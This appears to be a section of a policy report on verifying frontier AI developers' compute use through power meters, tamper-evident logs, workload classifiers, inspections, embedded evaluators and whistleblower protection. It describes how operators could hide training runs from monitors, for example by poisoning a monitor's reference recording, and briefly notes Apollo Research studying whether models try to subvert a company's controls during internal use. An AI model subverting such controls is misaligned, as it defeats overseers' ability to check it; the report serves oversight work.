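A separate meter on the computing equipment would narrow the range a good deal, because much of the uncertainty comes from guessing how much power goes to cooling. Hourly readings for each site would help even more. Tarnbrook reported a 60-day run on 100,000 chips, and only the Texas site is big enough to have hosted it. The readings there should show a long, steady load with a clear beginning and end. If they show two such loads, the official can ask about the second one, which would be much more useful than asking about a quarterly average.

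### The owner's own records

Compute use can be estimated from the chips' peak speed or, as Heim and colleagues also describe, from measurements of the machines at work. Counters inside each chip record how many instructions it has executed, and the network shows how much data passes between servers. Measurements give a closer figure than peak speed, but still only an upper limit for any single job.

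The limit on a large fleet's computing can still leave room for undeclared training runs. Tarnbrook had 441.6 million chip-hours in the quarter. At 34% utilisation, that is about 5.3 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for five training runs above 10²⁶. The company declared one. Accounting can show that a declared run was possible, and it can expose a company that reports more computing than its chips could have done, but it cannot rule out four undeclared runs.

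Heim and colleagues think it would be very hard or impossible for a customer to alter a cloud provider's billing records. When an AI developer or state owns its compute, its own engineers write the software that schedules jobs and records their hours, so its records offer far less assurance.

An outside auditor therefore has to recompute the company's totals. The company's infrastructure staff would collect the logs, and the regulator would receive both the company's totals and the auditor's. The auditor should get the logs as the machines produce them, because a company that hands over its records at the end of each quarter has had up to three months to alter them.

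Cryptography can help auditors detect changes to an owner's logs. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the independent scientists on the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, lists audit trails that are hard to falsify among the ways of checking AI developers. In a simple version, the owner computes a short digital fingerprint of each day's log and deposits it with the auditor. If anyone later changes the log, its fingerprint will no longer match the deposited one. The fingerprint does not prove that the log was accurate when the owner made it, so the auditor would also compare the log with records from other equipment, such as the power meters. Logs that show heavy use of 100,000 chips during a week when the site drew little power would be enough to justify a visit.

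### Telling one kind of job from another

Workload classification is an attempt to infer a computing job's type from its behaviour. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate. The chips would exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. Inference for customers looks different because requests arrive from outside all day in varying numbers.

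The evidence that software can make such distinctions is encouraging but limited. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished jobs across ten types of model with 95% accuracy. The classifiers were trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which holds technical measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Other researchers came close to that accuracy with other kinds of heavy computing, in some cases using only power measurements.

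Heim and colleagues doubt that these results would carry over to a frontier cluster. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the software and data were probably more uniform than in commercial use. They also tested few kinds of hardware and few job sizes. A regulator would also need to decide whether a job is a training run that the owner should have reported, which is different from recognising the type of model.

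Even a 5% error rate could be too high. Suppose an owner runs 1,000 large jobs in a quarter, two of which are reportable training runs, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. It would flag about 50 of the 998 ordinary jobs and probably both of the real ones, so about 50 of the 52 flags an official received would be false. There would also be about a one in ten chance that the classifier had missed at least one real run.

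Checking the size of jobs first removes most of this problem. Few jobs use more than, say, 30,000 chips at once, and an official can ask about each of them. The classifier would then only test what the owner has declared about those jobs, and someone would follow up where its result is uncertain. A false alarm is tolerable if it leads to a phone call rather than a public accusation.

In this scheme, the cloud provider prepares labelled examples of each kind of job and sets the classifier's thresholds. An owner that did this itself could mislabel examples, by accident or on purpose, and so train the classifier to accept jobs it should flag. An outside body should therefore choose the examples and watch the machines while they run.

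In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current feeding AI chips during 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. The sensor was a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable without cutting into it. A statistical model fitted only to the declared work (idling and inference) flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. Running continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

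Kimpson's monitor failed when its reference recording was bad. If the operator trained a model while the system was learning to recognize inference, the system could later miss hidden training, and an official would see the same clean record that an honest operator would produce.

The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If Tarnbrook put such a monitor on each of its 25,000 eight-chip servers and the rate held, the monitors would raise about 2,800 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too little evidence to establish a rate. A very large training run would set off thousands of monitors together, so an official could ignore isolated alarms. Nobody has yet published a test of this approach on a frontier cluster.

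Kimpson's experiment would help check an agreement that lets a site run models but not train them. Tarnbrook, however, is allowed to do both. The figure in its report that most needs checking is the 66 million chip-hours of internal use, but power draw cannot show whether an answer went to a paying customer or to one of Tarnbrook's own engineers.

An auditor could check that line indirectly against customer invoices and usage logs. Tarnbrook reports 110 million chip-hours of inference for customers, which would produce about 424 trillion tokens at the rate DeepSeek published. The records could show less because Tarnbrook's models may need much more computing per token than DeepSeek's, and some users may not pay. But if they accounted for only a twentieth of that output, the auditor would want to know whether some of the customer hours were really internal. The company's accountants keep the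 invoices for other reasons, and its financial auditors already examine them.

### Counting the machines in person

An inspector on site can compare serial numbers with the owner's list and the suppliers' records, and does not need to check all 25,000 servers. If one server in a hundred were missing or held different chips from those declared, a random sample of 300 would include at least one such server 95% of the time. A team could probably check a sample of that size in a few days.

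The sample covers only what is on the list, so an inspector who visits Texas and Ohio learns nothing about a third site that Tarnbrook left out. Inspection therefore works best after someone has compared the list with sales records and satellite images. The inspector should also have the right to walk through rooms that are not on the list.

Nothing in force in the United States gives anyone this job. The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to a CNBC article that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies keep considerable control over what these outsiders can see and publish. Illinois's independent audits will at least be compulsory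 from 2027. Legislators who want an audit to cover compute should explicitly require a chip count, since an auditor could otherwise review a company's safety policies thoroughly without visiting a data centre.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months with access to its systems and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model shortly before release cannot catch problems that arise earlier, as in the Hugging Face attack.

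Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published a letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on what would make such work credible. They asked that evaluators have no other significant business with the company, control what they publish, and see what the company's own senior risk assessors see. They also asked for protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.

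Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. Since mid-October, six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Two lower tiers give other evaluators less access, and those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish.

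Accenture, one of Anthropic's partners, does not meet the letter's conditions. Anthropic pays it directly for its evaluations, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide reports. An evaluator with such ties may still do honest work, but officials should give its conclusions less weight.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the information the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. The company offers evaluators access instead. In an earlier project, which Anthropic describes as separate from the embedded programme, METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October and saw data on training, compute and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). With that access, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving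 about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and thought that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also identified three unreleased models. One finished training in July, another between August and September, and the third between September and October. California's law would not have required Anthropic to announce any of those runs. An official who relied on chip counts would also have missed the acceleration, because it did not come from extra computing.

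The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason to keep the details from competitors, but not from a regulator or a congressional auditor with secure storage. A reporting law should give the regulator and the auditor the unredacted version.

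METR also compared one of Anthropic's reports with private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An official who read only the company's conclusion would not have known about this disagreement, which is the kind an outside check should reveal.

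OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives their subject as alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking partly at whether models try to subvert the company's controls during internal use, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and Goodfire will analyse models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These assignments could well uncover a dangerous model, but none of them audits how much compute OpenAI uses or for what.

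Critics found the terms narrower than Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reasonably argues that OpenAI acted voluntarily and the assessors are credible, but that the program does not meet the commitment.

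An evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI who suspects that a figure is wrong could compare it with the records of the company that rents out the computing power. An evaluator at Google or Meta would have to rely entirely on the developer for information, and would need access to the staff who run its data centres as well as those who build its models.

### Employees

An employee may be the only source of information about an undeclared site, or about a few people who have taken over the most capable model for themselves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists legal protection for whistleblowers as one of four ways to check developers, along with audits, software and hardware.

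Events at OpenAI show how easily this source can be lost. In October 2026 the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whoever is right, the power to dismiss staff for breaching confidentiality can strongly discourage them from speaking, even if the company doesn't intend that.

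Embedded evaluators cannot fill this gap under OpenAI's present terms. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee whom the company has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Assessors may ask to speak to other employees, but an engineer who is nervous about reporting on the chief executive will not want the company to arrange the meeting. That engineer needs the direct channel to the regulator or the auditor, and the law should protect anyone who uses it with reasonable grounds for suspicion, even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

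When no employees report a problem, outsiders can't tell whether the company is honest or its staff are afraid to speak. An official could learn a little more by interviewing randomly selected infrastructure staff each year. People who would never file a complaint may answer a direct question, and because the selection is random, nobody in the company could tell from an invitation who had raised a concern.

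### Checks between rival states

All these checks rely on a government that can fine the company or obtain a warrant. A state checking another state can do neither. The UN scientists think that developers could already, or soon, let others verify some facts, including how much compute they have, where it is, and how they divide it between training and inference. Verification between geopolitical rivals would require hardware that detects tampering, joint inspection of its components for hidden back doors, and supply chains secure enough to prevent anyone from diverting or altering chips before installation.

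Experts disagree widely about whether such hardware is feasible, with estimates in the brief ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". In the meantime, the brief suggests starting with self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails. Other options include fitting existing machines with tamper-detecting power meters and running the most sensitive work in neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together.

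Newer research concentrates on machines that a state has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way for an operator to prove to an auditor that nothing undeclared ran on a cluster, even when they have no processor that both trust. Equipment outside the chips records the data entering and leaving the cluster. Kimpson's coils also sit outside the chip, so an inspector need not trust the chip's maker. Neither technique helps with undeclared clusters, a problem that *Fingerprinting* expressly sets aside.

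Even small undeclared clusters are a serious weakness. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a state that develops a forbidden method at a small secret site, then uses it for a full training run on a large cluster that inspectors are watching. The inspectors would see permitted activity at the declared scale. The paper suggests that they also review the training code for signs of methods developed elsewhere. Owners will not readily agree, because the code is among their most valuable secrets.

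*How to Catch a GPU* assesses only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which are likely to be harder to overcome. One is that basic facts about a state's compute are sensitive, which the UN scientists describe as a trade-off between transparency and security. Another is that a developer can rent compute in a country outside the agreement and move work there, and the meters at home will show only a drop in activity.

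False alarms would also do more harm between states than between a regulator and a company. An official who wrongly suspects Tarnbrook wastes a week of an engineer's time, but a government that wrongly accuses a rival of secret training may wreck the agreement. A government that ignores a true alarm may lose much more. Any agreement would need a private channel for questions and a deadline for answers before either side goes public. The accused state would also need a way to clear itself, such as a short-notice visit to one named site.
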